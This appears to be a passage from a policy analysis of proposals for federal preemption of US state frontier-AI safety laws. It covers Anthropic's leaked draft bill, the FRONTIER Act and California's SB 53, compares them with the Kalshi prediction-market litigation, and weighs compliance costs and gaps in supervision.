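The draft would displace state laws on public disclosure, independent evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights. The FRONTIER Act would displace a similar set of laws. Anthropic's version would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin argues that this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model.

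Anthropic had said in June that Congress shouldn't override state law unless a federal law was at least as strong as the framework Anthropic was proposing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the preemption wording "not precise enough". He promised to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

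Cimino's statement also explains why Anthropic offered preemption. According to Cimino, some members of Congress have deep reservations about an AI law that doesn't limit regulation at either the state or the federal level. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, quoted the statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) and replied that the draft was not the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic had said it would require in exchange for preemption.

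Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 7 December. He admitted that the preemption clause was too broad and said federal rules should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese news report that reproduces the statement. The leaked text, by contrast, barred states from adding their own disclosure or evaluation rules. Anthropic's revised wording will show how much of the change reaches the bill.

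### One national rule or many state laws

Supporters of a national rule mostly argue that developers shouldn't face a different law in every state. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say it would give the largest developers one clear standard and spare smaller companies (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) gives the example of California's AB 2013, which makes developers of any size publish summaries of their training data, so a small open-source project has the same duty as a leading laboratory.

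The cost of a patchwork of state laws depends on whether a company can satisfy several states at once. Suppose three states require safety audits that would cost a developer $4 million, $5 million and $6 million. If the strictest audit satisfies all three, the developer pays $6 million, the same as if only that state had a law. If each state requires its own auditor and method, the developer pays for all three audits, a total of $15 million.

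SB 53 and the RAISE Act are closer to the cheaper case, because a developer can meet both laws' deadlines by reporting every serious incident within 72 hours, and within 24 when lives are in danger. Compliance costs could rise as states pass more laws. Massachusetts is considering a safety bill, and California lawmakers have advanced a measure on audits.

Advocates of state laws reply that states have acted while Congress has not. Anthropic (2025) made this argument when it endorsed SB 53, saying it preferred federal rules but that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on them. States can also try different approaches and learn from one another, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes them doing. Anthropic's draft took its thresholds for catastrophic harm from California law, which is some evidence that Congress can learn from states too.

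A federal minimum would preserve those experiments, but it wouldn't give companies the single rulebook many of them want, and it might lose the votes of the members Cimino described. A compromise could set uniform rules for paperwork, such as the format and deadline of incident reports, while letting states demand stricter safety measures. LawAI favoured a broadly similar approach in its review of the June draft, calling for narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

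### A weaker legal position than Kalshi's

An AI developer that wanted to defeat SB 53 on preemption grounds today would have much less to work with than Kalshi had.

| | Prediction markets | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Federal statute | Commodity Exchange Act | None for frontier safety; general laws on exports and consumer protection apply |
| Exclusive-jurisdiction clause | Yes, for swaps on licensed exchanges | None |
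| Federal licence to serve the US public | Required | None |
| Agency | CFTC, which licenses and supervises exchanges | No licensing agency; a Commerce Department centre, CAISI, evaluates models |
| Federal duties that might conflict with state law | Impartial access for traders, among others | None on frontier safety |

Kalshi has lost three of its four appeals even with that clause and a licence. A developer challenging SB 53 couldn't argue that Congress had taken over the field of frontier safety, or that obeying California would mean breaking a federal safety rule. Its better arguments would be that the law compels speech or burdens trade between states. The Supreme Court made the trade argument harder in 2023, when it upheld a California law that effectively set standards for pig farms in other states.

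A new statute could reverse this comparison. If Congress expressly displaced state laws on "AI development", developers could rely on clearer text than Kalshi can, because the Commodity Exchange Act never mentions sports betting. Courts would still have to decide what counts as development. A state law that requires hospitals to check an AI system's diagnoses regulates use. A law that bars chatbots from encouraging self-harm also seems to regulate use, but a developer might have to retrain its model to comply.

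That line could cause as much litigation as the word "swap". Even the June draft's effect on its most obvious targets, the three states' frontier laws, was uncertain. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said only that the draft "could" preempt them.

### Whether a change of leadership reverses policy

The CFTC fought Kalshi over election contracts, but under new leaders it sued states in support of the exchanges. AI policy has already reversed in a similar way. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government, and Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025.

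The administration has made no such reversal on preemption. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that seven months after the December order, the administration issued a proposal that named a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", even though Colorado had already repealed it. The Justice Department's filing in the xAI case followed in August.

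The administration has, however, become more willing to police AI companies itself, which shows that policy can shift a lot under the same president. In June it ordered Anthropic to keep two models from foreign nationals. In November the Justice Department created a task force to coordinate its civil and criminal enforcement on AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

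The lesson applies to AI to the extent that developers rely on an executive order or an agency's opinion, which a successor can withdraw. It applies less to statutes, which only Congress can repeal. But the Commodity Exchange Act's jurisdiction clause stayed the same when the CFTC changed its position, so a statute can leave an agency's leaders a lot of discretion over how to use it.

### Whether states can force AI companies out

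Utah charged Kalshi and its founders with felonies, and Kalshi reportedly withdrew its sports contracts before any appeals court had ruled on the law there. There seems to be no public case of an AI developer pulling a major model from an American state under similar pressure.

xAI had a strong reason to consider it. If Minnesota treated each image as a separate violation, 1,000 images could cost the company up to $500 million. For about four weeks, between the trial judge's ruling and the appeals court's, xAI had no injunction to protect it. Yet there is no report that it withdrew Grok from Minnesota. The company says it already forbids the images that the law covers, so it may have thought that it could comply, or that the appeal would succeed in time.

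Other companies have also changed what they offer in particular places. Meta left Texas and Illinois out of its 2024 facial recognition test, though it was withholding a new feature, not removing one people already used. Italy's ban on ChatGPT is a closer parallel to Utah, because the data-protection authority didn't wait for a court to settle the legal questions. A national regulator, at least, can therefore force out an AI service quickly.

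The current frontier laws give developers little reason to leave. Kalshi couldn't comply with Utah's gambling ban and keep selling sports contracts there, whereas a developer can comply with SB 53 by publishing documents and reporting incidents. If a developer made $300 million a year in California, it would make no sense to leave to avoid $10 million in compliance costs. People in other states can also read the published safety plans, so such a law can have effects well beyond California. A state law that banned a product outright or threatened executives with prison would better test the lesson from prediction markets.

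### Preemption without federal supervision

If states lose their power over a product and the federal agency doesn't regulate it, nobody supervises it, as the Ninth Circuit recognised in Kalshi's case. The same could happen with AI, but Congress hasn't overridden state laws on frontier AI, so the evidence so far comes from proposals.

The 2025 moratorium would have created the largest gap, because it would have suspended state laws without adding federal ones. *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, a critique of the White House's later plan for legislation, similarly objects that the plan would mostly eliminate the California and New York laws without replacing them.

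Anthropic's draft would create federal duties but make them hard to update. Hashim notes that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. If that happened, states couldn't respond with stricter requirements, and only a new act of Congress could fix the problem.

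The gap would be only partial. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, attorneys general from eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October under general laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while speeding up safety testing. A law that preempted only AI safety rules might still allow such cases, and Anthropic says its draft preserves the states' common law on liability. The federal government also showed in June that it can use its power over exports to restrict a model quickly.

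But lawsuits usually come after someone has been hurt, and export controls are poorly suited to checking a developer's safety tests at home. SB 53 makes companies disclose their plans and incidents whether or not anyone has sued. Congress could avoid losing that information by keeping each state requirement in force until its federal replacement has taken effect and an agency has the staff to enforce it.
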